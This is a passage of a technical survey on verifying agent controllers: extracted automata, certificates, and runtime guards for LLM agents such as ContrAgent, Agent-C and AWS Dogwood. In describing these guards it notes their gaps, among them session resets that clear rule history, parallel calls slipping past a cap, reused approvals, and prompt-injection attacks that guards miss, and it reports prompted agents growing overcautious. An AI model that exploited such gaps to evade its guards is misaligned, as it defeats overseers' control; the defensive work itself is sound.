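Researchers were already extracting finite-state models from recurrent networks in the 1990s. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a deep network so that a solver can verify the tree. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2019) rounded a recurrent network's memory to a few discrete values and extracted an automaton from the result. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, turned small recurrent networks trained on algorithmic tasks into Python programs.

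### Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues carry out the whole process in a system called Lexpop. It works on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are probabilistic environments whose state the agent sees only through observations. The task is to maximize either the probability of reaching a target or the reward collected on the way there. Lexpop has a complete model of each environment and uses learning only to avoid searching for the controller directly. That search becomes too large because the numbers of possible controllers and of possible beliefs about the hidden state grow so quickly.

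Lexpop trains a network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. PPO needs a lot of fresh experience, and the model checker Storm was too slow to simulate it. Hudák and colleagues therefore use Storm only to read the model and convert it into numerical tables. Their own simulator uses these tables to run 256 copies of the environment in parallel. Training for 4,000 iterations took about 23 minutes on a laptop processor.

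Lexpop trains the agent on a reward that differs from the quantity it finally reports. On tasks that ask for the highest chance of reaching a target, the agent gets 40 points for reaching it and no penalty for failing, because penalties usually made it too cautious. Training also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, although the specifications contain no discount. With 0.99 the best behavior changed significantly, and with 0.999 training became unstable. Storm evaluates the extracted controller on the original, undiscounted objective, so the reported value does not depend on the training score.

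To extract a controller, Lexpop records more than a million steps of the trained network's observations and actions. Either of two methods then builds the controller from this log, without using the network's internals.

The first is Alergia, an algorithm that learns automata from examples. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree in which histories with the same beginning share a branch. Then it merges points of the tree whose recorded futures differ by no more than chance would explain. For example, in a refund network that always behaves correctly, the next approval after the history "request, no approval" triggers a payment. The same is true if two empty steps follow the request, so Alergia merges these points. Before any request, an approval alone triggers no payment, so Alergia keeps this point separate from them and merges it with the points that follow a payment. The two remaining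 groups are the memory states *waiting* and *idle* of the handwritten controller. If the network's behavior comes from a finite-state controller, Alergia converges to that controller as the data grow without limit. The user can't easily control the size of the result.

The second method, the self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), trains another network to imitate the first, with a memory that can only be in one of N states. Koul and colleagues round each memory unit separately, so twenty units with three values each allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, memory states. SIG instead computes a probability for each of the N states and draws one. A random draw would block the gradients that training relies on, so SIG trains with a smooth approximation that gradually approaches a single choice. After training, a program runs every combination of memory state and observation through the network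 once and records the probabilities of each action and next memory state in a table, which is the controller.

Storm then forms the product, which is now a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The controller's value follows from a set of linear equations, one for each product state. The refund controller with the faulty timeout shows how this works. It returns to idle if a step in *waiting* brings neither a request nor an approval. Suppose that approval is present at each step with probability 1/2 and a request arrives with probability 1/10, independently. Let x be the probability that the controller pays before it drops the request. An approval leads to payment. A further request without approval, which has probability 1/20, leaves the controller waiting. Anything else makes it drop the request. Therefore

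x = 1/2 + x/20,

and x is 10/19, about 53%.

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that combines a search over beliefs with a search over controllers. SAYNT had 30 minutes for each benchmark. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of success. Each Lexpop figure is the average of ten runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of the results.

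| Benchmark | States | Observations | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia (exact) | SIG (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 22 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | 2,700 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | 2,200 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | 3,700 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 21,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
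| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 889 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

SAYNT performs about as well as Lexpop on the maze and clearly better on rocks-16, where full knowledge of the model helps it. Lexpop's controllers perform much better on the five larger benchmarks, and the performance lost in extraction is small compared with that lead. The SIG controllers have 3 memory states, and those from Alergia have between 4 and 20. Alergia's controllers took up to six times as long to verify because they are larger.

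A controller with three memory states can still be too large to read, because its table also grows with the number of observations. The table for the maze has 66 entries, which a person can go through in a few minutes. The one for evade-n17 has about 474,000. The exact value of the evade-n17 controller can still be computed, but no one can be expected to notice a gap in the specification by reading its table.

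### Training against the worst case

All these values hold for one model, and a designer rarely knows the environment that precisely. The refund agent's supervisor, for instance, might respond promptly or very slowly. The robust version of Lexpop accepts a finite family of models that share states, actions and observations but differ in probabilities and rewards. It scores a controller by its worst value across the family.

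This version repeats the loop. After each extraction, the tool PAYNT searches the family for the model in which the controller does worst. Lexpop adds that model to its training set and resumes training. Each older model gets 40% as many simulators as the one added after it, so that the network focuses on the newest model but still trains on the earlier ones.

Hudák and colleagues tested this on seven families, each with 140 to 12,000 models, and allowed one hour for each run. The baseline was RFPG, which improves a finite-state controller directly by following gradients computed from the worst model. RFPG did better on the two families with the smallest state spaces. On the others, Lexpop was usually better, sometimes by a lot. In a drone task with 3,200 models, its controllers reached a worst-case success probability of 0.59, against 0.01 for RFPG. That comparison is uneven because RFPG's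 calculations were so slow that Hudák and colleagues had to restrict it to a single memory state.

Choosing the worst model to train on matters. When models were chosen at random instead, training on the drone family became unstable, and the extracted controller's worst-case value fell far below the network's score on its training models.

Extraction also loses more in this setting, because a single policy needs more memory to cope with hidden states and an unknown model. In one family of 7,056 obstacle-avoidance tasks, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues trained an imitating network without the restriction to finitely many memory states, and it matched the original. The loss therefore came from the controller's limit of ten memory states rather than from the imitation.

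### Language models as the source of the controller

Lexpop needs a simulator and a reward. A language model has already absorbed a great deal of knowledge about everyday tasks, and some researchers extract controllers from that. Yang, Neary and Topcu (2025), in *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, present GLM2FSA, an algorithm that Yang (2022) first described when such models were much weaker. It turns a short task description such as "turn right at the stop sign" into an automaton:

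1. GPT-4 lists the steps of the task and then the substeps of each step.
2. GPT-4 rewrites these in a fixed vocabulary, such as "pedestrian observed" and "stop", so that they match the model of the environment.
3. A parser picks out verb phrases and keywords. Each step becomes a state, and keywords determine the transitions. "If no car, cross", for example, becomes a transition that the automaton takes only when there is no car.
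4. The model checker NuSMV tests the product of the automaton and a driving model against LTL formulas.

The first automaton for the right turn failed. GPT-4's instructions were to wait for any pedestrian to pass, then any car, and then turn. NuSMV automatically found a run in which a pedestrian is present when the car turns, because the controller does not check for pedestrians again after checking for cars. A user had to interpret this counterexample and change the prompt so that the controller turns only when both are absent at the same step. The new automaton passed.

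Yang and colleagues generated 200 controllers for eight driving tasks and checked them against five specifications. After at most two rounds of correction, over 90% met the specifications. Yang and colleagues say they didn't use synthesis because the specifications cover only critical requirements. A controller that makes a turn can't be synthesized from a specification that doesn't describe how to turn, though the same specification can be used to reject a controller that turns into a pedestrian. Formulas are also easy to get wrong. The paper's pedestrian rule, as printed, requires at every step that a pedestrian is present and the car does not move, but the text describes a rule that the car does not move *if* a pedestrian is present. Yang and colleagues presumably gave NuSMV the correct version, since no controller could satisfy the printed one on an empty road.

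GLM2FSA prompts a language model for a procedure and then checks it. *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) instead uses the language model to judge examples. The system plays the video game Minecraft and follows instructions such as "collect diamonds but sleep at night". It represents both the skill and the constraint as deterministic finite automata, which read a sequence of events and accept or reject it.

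CEDAR first selects the symbols that matter for the instruction from an inventory of 1,429, which covers actions, objects and facts such as "it is night". A learning algorithm then asks the language model GPT-5.5 whether sequences of events fit the instruction, and builds an automaton from the answers. Because GPT-5.5 sometimes answers wrongly, the algorithm compares two histories over many possible continuations and treats them as different only if the answers disagree more often than the expected error rate would produce.

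To test a skill, the agent follows the shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state. If the automaton accepts but the goal has not been reached in the game, or if no path works, the recorded events become a counterexample. The algorithm gives this evidence priority over GPT-5.5's answers and rebuilds the automaton. For constraints, a person can also supply counterexamples, and one of the researchers gave eight to teach "sleep at night".

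Automata are useful because a program can combine them exactly. The intersection of a skill and a constraint accepts only the sequences that both accept. For diamond mining and sleeping at night, the automata have 7 and 9 states, and their intersection has 17 reachable states out of 63 possible states. Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR, using this combined automaton, with Voyager and CodeAct, two agents in which a language model writes programs. They ran both of these agents with and without an added check that the agent sleeps at night. CEDAR found a diamond and slept at night in all five of its trials, while the four code-writing versions did both in none of their 20. The added check ran only after a program finished, so a long mining program could continue after dark. With only five trials, the 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's success rate is 48% to 100%.

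The intersection enforces the constraint as the automaton represents it, which may not be what the user meant. If CEDAR learned the refund rules but left "approval present" out of its symbols, no automaton over those symbols could express the approval rule. The agent could then pay every customer, reach an accepting state and trigger no correction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions can go unnoticed and that testing by execution can miss rare errors. When they deliberately damaged correct automata, simulation found the fault in 94% of cases on average, but in only 49% for emerald ore. They do not regard the learned constraints as certified safety specifications.

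### What the proof covers

The proof applies only to the extracted controller, not to the network. Suppose the refund network loses track of a request after 5,000 steps without approval. Lexpop cuts off its simulated episodes after about 600 steps, so in a log of these episodes the network always pays at the first approval. Alergia returns the two-state controller, and the model checker proves that it meets the duty to pay. But the network breaks this rule whenever the supervisor is away for 5,000 steps. However closely the network and the controller agree on the recorded steps, they may differ in situations that the log doesn't include.

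Small probabilities cause a similar problem. Alergia estimates probabilities from frequencies, so an unapproved payment that the network makes once in a billion steps will probably be missing from the log and have probability zero in the controller. SIG has the opposite fault, because the function that produces its probabilities never returns exactly zero. The controller would therefore have a tiny chance of paying without approval at every step, and over infinitely many such steps it would break the approval rule with probability one. These tiny probabilities barely affect the average scores in Lexpop's benchmarks, but they matter for a rule that must never fail. A designer can set the smallest probabilities to zero, but then needs to check the new controller.

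The obvious remedy is to deploy the controller instead of the network. The proof then covers the agent that runs, within the modeled environment, but the agent loses value, as the benchmarks show. Lexpop is designed to produce such a controller. The remedy also requires a finite list of observations. An agent that reads customers' messages and writes replies has no such list, so a table can't replace it.

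Extraction from language-model agents is therefore mostly used to describe them. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) use a language model to sort an agent's raw actions and observations into a few categories, then apply Alergia to 20 such simplified runs of each task. This gives a Markov chain of the agent and its surroundings together, in which an analyst can see loops, detours and frequent errors. The chain summarizes those runs but does not prove anything about later ones. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds finite-state machines from recorded runs in milliseconds and uses them to predict an agent's next step, predict failures and stop runs early.

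Researchers can tie the controller more closely to the network by dividing the network's internal memory into regions instead of sampling its behavior. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of that memory, which limits the approach to small networks. Lexpop avoids this growth by treating the network as a black box, but its proof therefore doesn't cover the network.

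### Proving the network correct with a certificate

Another approach keeps the network as the controller and proves a property of it directly. The proof is a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions that a program can check one step at a time. For safety, the certificate describes an invariant, and for liveness, it bounds how far away the good event is.

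Suppose the shop requires three approvals before each refund. Let V be the number of approvals a waiting customer still needs. V never rises during the wait, falls by one at every approval and can't go below zero, so the wait must end if approvals keep coming. Computer scientists call V a ranking function and have long used such functions to prove that programs terminate.

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) applies the idea to any LTL formula. For each state of the combined graph that a model checker searches, V is an upper bound on how many accepting transitions can still occur. If V is finite in every reachable state, no run can contain infinitely many accepting transitions, so no counterexample exists. For the two-state refund controller, V is zero everywhere because the search never reached the accepting state *ignored*. Bounded synthesis assigns similar numbers, but they count the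 visits to accepting states already made.

If the environment is random, the function only needs to fall on average, and such a function is called a supermartingale certificate. Suppose the usual refund rules apply and the supervisor approves at each step with probability 1/2. Let W be 2 while a customer is waiting, 2 when the agent is idle, and 0 immediately after a payment. From *waiting*, the expected next value of W is ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, so W falls by 1 on average. From *idle*, W can't rise above 2. After a payment there is no condition, so W may rise again. W starts each wait at 2, loses 1 per step on average and can't become negative, so the expected wait is at most two steps. A wait of finite expected length ends with probability one, so the three values and the check of each case prove that every request leads to a payment with probability one.

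For a neural controller in a large or continuous environment, nobody can write W by hand. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to train a second network as the certificate. A learner adjusts this network until the conditions hold at a sample of states. A verifier then uses a constraint solver to search the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and continues training. If the solver proves there is none, the certificate is valid. Designers can train the controller in the same loop. The solver needs a complete model of how the environment behaves, as model checking does.

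*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can supply the certificate. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a value function, which gives the expected total discounted reward from each state under a policy. The paper considers requirements of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B", which can be combined to cover all of LTL. For the refund agent, A is a waiting customer and B a payment. One of the paper's two reward schemes gives one point whenever B holds, and also in states after which neither A nor B will ever occur again. As a policy gets closer to B, its next reward is discounted less, so the value rises on average. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1−γ) for a discount factor γ, gives a function that falls on average until B occurs. The paper proves that this function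 is a valid certificate if the policy meets the requirement with probability one and the expected time to reach a rewarded state is bounded.

They tested the theorem on a maze of 20 by 20 cells in which every attempted move goes sideways with probability 1/3. For each of eight specifications, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that does not. The certificate passed the check for all eight correct policies and failed it for the other eight, which matched the results of the probabilistic model checker PRISM. One of the rejected policies satisfied its specification with probability 0.83.

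In a maze this small, a program can calculate the value function exactly and check every state. In a larger environment, a neural network has to approximate it, which Abate and colleagues leave to future work. An approximate certificate proves nothing until its conditions are verified. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) reports that certificates and controllers obtained by deep learning remain difficult to verify against hard constraints. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes several ways to verify these conditions. One is to simulate many runs, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over a limited period. Another is to check the conditions at selected points and limit how quickly the certificate can change between them.

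Some researchers build in the guarantee during training. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together, to guarantee a minimum probability of reaching a goal without entering unsafe states. In *Automated Synthesis of Verified Neural Network Controllers from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, O'Quinn and Taylor (2025) construct a neural network from temporal logic formulas so that it satisfies them.

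Unlike extraction, a certificate covers the network that runs, but it gives a reader no table to inspect. It is also harder to obtain for an agent with memory. The policies Abate and colleagues tested had access to the complete state of the maze. A certificate for a recurrent refund network would have to satisfy its conditions for every combination of values the network's memory can take, whereas the extracted controller has two memory states to check.

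## Guarding a capable agent with a small checked controller

Extraction and certificates are both unsuited to a large language model that reads customers' messages and writes replies. A third approach leaves the model unchanged and checks only its actions. A small component called the runtime guard sits between the agent and its tools, and it permits, blocks or replaces each action the agent proposes before the action takes effect.

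The case for this arrangement is that an agent's actions are much simpler than the process that produces them. A model may have billions of weights, but its call to a refund tool consists of a name and a few arguments, such as an order number and an amount. A guard can block a payment that lacks approval without anyone knowing why the model proposed it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a guard of this kind, says the approach depends on the rules being easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. A guard also avoids the performance loss that comes with extraction.

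### From rules to a table

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that builds guards from temporal rules. It starts with predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of a proposed tool call and the session's history. One predicate checks whether the agent is calling a given tool, another whether an argument is below a limit, and another whether the number of calls so far is below a limit. Ordinary program code evaluates the predicates, so the same call after the same history always gets the same result.

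The predicates serve as the atomic propositions of a rule in finite-trace LTL. ContrAgent translates the rule into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts the runs satisfying it. Code outside the automaton keeps the running totals, compares them with their limits and passes in only the results, so the automaton remains finite. Before a tool runs, the guard computes the state the automaton would reach after the proposed call. If no continuation from that state can satisfy the rule, the guard blocks the call.

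Now let a capable language model run the refund service. The approval rule and the open-request rule together give an automaton with three states: *idle*, *waiting* and *broken*, which any forbidden payment leads to. Blocking every call that leads to *broken* gives this guard:

| Guard state | No request, no approval | Approval only | Request only | Request and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle (start) | block payment | block payment | block payment | permit payment |
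| waiting | block payment | permit payment | block payment | permit payment |

An executed payment takes the guard to *idle*, and a request that arrives without one takes it to *waiting*. At the three entries that permit payment, the handwritten controller always pays. The guard leaves that decision to the model, along with everything else the model does, such as looking up orders and writing messages. A short session might go like this:

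| Step | Input | The model proposes | Guard | Guard state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request only | a payment, because the customer insists | blocks | waiting |
| 2 | neither | looking up the order | permits | waiting |
| 3 | approval only | a payment | permits | idle |
| 4 | approval only | the same payment again | blocks | idle |
| 5 | request only | a farewell message that ends the session | permits | waiting |

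Step 4 shows why the guard needs memory. Approval is still present, so a check based only on the current call would allow the second payment.

A model checker can prove that this guard keeps both safety rules without any model of the LLM. It replaces the LLM with a machine that may or may not propose a payment at each step, regardless of what happened before. Two guard states, four inputs and two proposals give 16 combinations, and in all of them a payment goes through only if approval is present and a request is open or just arriving. The proof therefore covers any LLM used with the guard, including one that an attacker has manipulated or one not yet built. The same check fails for the duty to pay, and the counterexample is an LLM that never proposes a payment.

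### Shields

Researchers developed this arrangement for reinforcement learning before anyone used it on language models. A learning agent finds out what its actions do by trying them, which is unacceptable if some of them are disastrous. Alshiekh, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, synthesize a guard, which they call a shield, from safety rules and a coarse model of the environment. As in reactive synthesis, they set up a game between the agent and the environment and compute the winning region, the set of positions from which the agent can keep the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits every action certain to keep the game inside this region.

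For the two refund safety rules, the winning region consists of *idle* and *waiting*, and checking the next step is enough because withholding payment is always safe. Other tasks require looking further ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank must never overflow, and its valve must keep each new setting for a while. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the open valve adds up to two litres a second, and the valve must keep a new setting for three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but up to six more litres could flow in before the valve can close, which would make the tank overflow. A guard that waited for the first violation could reach a point where closing the valve breaks one rule and leaving it open breaks the other. A shield forbids opening the valve at 95 litres because that move leaves the winning region.

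Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for a shield. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. Either way, it works during and after training. The safety guarantee requires the coarse model to allow everything the real environment can do. If the real valve lets in three litres a second and the model allows only less, the shield's calculations are wrong.

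### What blocking can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a single run and can only stop it can enforce nothing but safety properties. The monitor may stop a run only when every continuation would break the rule, because stopping earlier would cut off behavior the rule allows. It must also stop every run that breaks the rule, and it must decide to do so after finitely many steps. Every violation must therefore show up after finitely many steps, which is the definition of a safety property. Such a monitor still cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot make a refund agent "pay within thirty days", because stopping the agent on day 29 does not keep the deadline from passing.

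Work on runtime verification, which checks runs as they happen, uses four verdicts that make this limit visible at every step. Xiao and colleagues adopt them for ContrAgent:

| Verdict | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| permanently satisfied | every continuation satisfies the rule | "at least one payment occurs", once the agent has paid |
| satisfied for now | the run so far satisfies the rule, but some continuation does not | the approval rule, as long as every payment had approval |
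| violated for now | the run so far violates the rule, but some continuation satisfies it | the duty to pay, while a request is open |
| permanently violated | every continuation violates the rule | the approval rule, after a payment without approval |

A blocker acts only when a proposed call would make a rule permanently violated. No call can do that to the duty to pay while the session is open, because the duty is a liveness property. In the session above, it is violated for now after steps 1 and 2, satisfied for now after steps 3 and 4, and violated for now again after step 5. The violation becomes final when the session closes. Blocking any single action would not make the rule true. The guard could have blocked the farewell message, but the model could then have kept chatting indefinitely without paying.

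A designer can replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as "answer every request within ten steps", where an answer is either a payment or a handover to a human colleague. The deadline is a safety property, and at the tenth step the guard can block everything except an answer. The handover has to be an option because, if only payments counted and the supervisor had not responded by the tenth step, a payment would break the approval rule and any other action would break the deadline.

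ContrAgent's advance checks would miss this trap. They test whether some run satisfies all the rules together, and a run in which the supervisor acts promptly does. The rules are satisfiable but not realizable, and solving the game used to build a shield reveals the difference. ContrAgent also supports the shortest possible deadline, which requires the model's next action after some event to be a call to a given tool. It sends the model a message asking for that call and rejects anything else.

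For requirements without a deadline, ContrAgent checks at the end of the session which obligations are still open and asks the model to fulfil them. In the refund session, this message would come at step 5 and mention the unpaid request. If the model ignores it, ContrAgent records a failure so that the shop can see the omission, but the check cannot force the payment.

Other guards change the agent's actions. Depending on the rule, ContrAgent can redirect a blocked call to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a human. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties beyond safety. For example, if a rule requires that a confirmation eventually follow each refund, the monitor can hold the refund until the model issues the confirmation, then release both.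 If the confirmation never comes, the refund is never made and the rule still holds. This works because the refund, which creates the obligation, is the agent's own action. The duty to pay, however, starts with a customer's request, which no guard can take back. To enforce it, the guard would have to make the payment itself once approval arrives, which would make it the refund controller again.

### Constraints during generation

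A model whose call is blocked may try the same call again. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, intervenes while the model is still writing the call. Developers write rules using predicates such as *before*, *after*, *forall* and *exists*. One rule allows a call for order details only if an earlier call has found the customer's user ID, and the order exists and belongs to that user. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic, and a constraint solver checks whether the calls made so far, plus the new one, satisfy them.

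If a tool call fails the check, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different tool name or argument, with a penalty on the rejected text. It repeats this until a call passes or the retries run out. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, so a rejected call has alternatives that are also likely. With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate a single argument. With closed models, it resamples whole calls because the providers do not release all the probabilities.

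Agent-C's rules can also use the shop's records. In the PayPal case, the rule compares the proposed payment method with the one recorded for the order, and the recorded method may not appear in any earlier call. With this rule, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human. The rule also accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", although the shop's written policy allows only a gift card that the customer already has.

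The main test was τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance measures how well the agent's tool calls kept to the policy, and utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed within the policy:

| Model | Conformance, unguarded | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, unguarded | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
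| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C's 100% conformance follows from its design, since it executes no call that its own rules forbid. Utility is more informative, because a guard could reach perfect conformance by blocking everything. Utility rose with Agent-C, but part of the gain comes from the measure, which doesn't count tasks that an unguarded agent finishes by breaking a rule.

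Differences between guards were larger with weaker models. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, completed 26% of the shop tasks within the policy without a guard and 53% with Agent-C. It completed 37% with AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules. With DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges the agent's output, it completed 10%, fewer than with no guard.

### Contracts compiled to automata

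Agent-C calls a solver at every step, while ContrAgent does most of its computation before the run. Each ContrAgent rule is a contract made up of an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent, with a separate automaton for each. ContrAgent can therefore report whether a fault lies with the agent or with its environment, such as a policy service that returned invalid data. It stores the part of each formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy and updates it after each event, so the computation per check does not grow with the length of the session.

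Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. In some tasks the procedures permit what the customer wants, and success is the share of these that the agent completes. In the others they forbid it, and safety is the share of these in which the agent does not carry it out. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

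| Setup | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompted agent became too cautious as the procedures grew longer. Its success fell from 87% on tasks with one or two constraints to 18% on those with ten or more, where the agent guarded by ContrAgent completed every permitted task. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a current frontier model may follow long instructions much better. The comparison with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, matters more for the argument. With that model, safety with prompted procedures dropped to 45%. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, but its success fell from 90% to 68% because a guard cannot make the model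 more skilled.

ContrAgent did less well when Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs, from 23 models, in which the agent had broken a procedure. The contracts caught about 75% of these runs. Correcting errors in the most influential predicate raised the share by only 0.3 percentage points, so the misses came mainly from gaps in the contracts, which proofs about the automaton cannot fix.

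The second benchmark, AgentDojo, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email. ContrAgent marks a value as untrusted if it came from a tool's output and the user did not mention it. It blocks consequential calls aimed at an untrusted value unless that value is one of the task's legitimate targets. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. However, the list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, which a shop would not have for a new request. A variant that learned contracts from the recorded attacks let through only 0.79% of attacks, but Xiao and colleagues tested it on those same attacks.

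Across all 22 models in that test, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. They distracted the agent from its task or changed the text of its reply, which a guard on tool calls does not inspect.

On the other two benchmarks, the automata grade finished sessions. R-Judge tests whether a grader can tell if an agent behaved unsafely. On its 571 records, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its flags were right. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed between 25% and 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a procedural rule. Most of the violations were of a single rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude completed 19% to 59% of the tasks in all four attempts with no violation.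 The automaton treats trivial and important rules alike, so whoever writes the rules has to decide which ones should stop a transaction.

Xiao and Liu both work at Sponsio Labs, the company whose open-source software ContrAgent grew out of.

### Amazon's Dogwood and Greenlight

Cloud customers can already buy guards of this type. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about agents' tool calls. AWS's older rule language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately. Dogwood adds conditions on the agent's earlier actions, written in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. This logic extends temporal logic with time limits and with variables for values such as account numbers. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the rules. It denies every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

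AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* works through an example close to the refund agent, a bank's customer-service agent that reverses disputed charges. Among its rules are these:

- The agent may issue refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500 each.
- A refund of more than $500 requires a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes.
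- The agent may attempt at most three refunds on the same account in an hour.

Unlike the refund agent's simple approval rule, this approval rule names the charge, so the agent cannot use one customer's approval to refund another. But the rule only checks whether an approval has occurred, and a refund does not use up the approval. Within half an hour of one approval, the agent could refund the same $2,000 charge three times without breaking any of these rules, unless the payment tool itself rejects duplicates. The open-request rule is meant to prevent this.

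Dogwood can express single-use approvals. In AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a trading agent needs the advisor's consent for each trade above $25,000, so the policy allows such a trade only if no trade has completed since the last approval.

Agents can send several calls at once, and this creates a trap that AWS itself describes, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* recounts. A rule caps an agent's transfers at $5,000 in total. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them has settled. Dogwood's history records a request event when the agent makes a call and a response event when the tool has finished, and the outcome depends on which of the two the rule adds up:

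| Transfer | Total of responses | Decision | Total of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first $2,000 | $0 | permit | $2,000 | permit |
| second $2,000 | $0 | permit | $4,000 | permit |
| third $2,000 | $0 | permit | $6,000 | deny |

The two rules differ by one word. Counting requests is safer, but it also counts failed attempts, so a customer whose refund fails three times for technical reasons has to wait up to an hour to try again. The rule for large trades appears to have the same weakness as the unsafe cap. As printed, it refers to completed trades, so the same approval would also cover a second large trade sent while the first is still in progress.

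According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history, so an agent that is allowed three refunds per session gets three more by opening another. A shop that wants a monthly limit per customer has to enforce it elsewhere, for example in the payment system.

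Dogwood's history conditions refer only to past events, so the engine can decide them as soon as a call arrives. These are safety rules, which a blocker can enforce. InfoQ reports that liveness properties were still on the roadmap when AWS released Dogwood. The engine also returns only a verdict on each call. AWS gives the example of a rule to remove a Social Security number from a note before the agent stores it. Dogwood can block the note but cannot edit it.

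Cedar comes with tools that analyze a set of rules mathematically, but in August these tools did not support Dogwood's temporal conditions. A company could run its history-based rules, but it could not use these tools to prove that the rules never contradict each other or leave a gap.

AWS addressed this in December 2026 with Greenlight, a service in preview. A language model drafts the rules from a company's documents, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and staff review the drafts. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, which draws on Amazon's announcement and an IEEE Spectrum article, Greenlight translates the Dogwood rules into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AWS's verification tools then test whether the rules contradict each other or leave gaps when combined with the agent's tools. Greenlight converts the approved rules into SQL, a database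 language, for use at run time, when each check adds a few tens of milliseconds.

When the search finds a path that breaks a rule, Greenlight returns it as a counterexample. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) adds that teams can see which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked before they accept it. This helps because a rule can be proved consistent and still block half of a shop's legitimate refunds. Either the gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that AWS built on Dogwood, enforces the rules outside the agent's own software.

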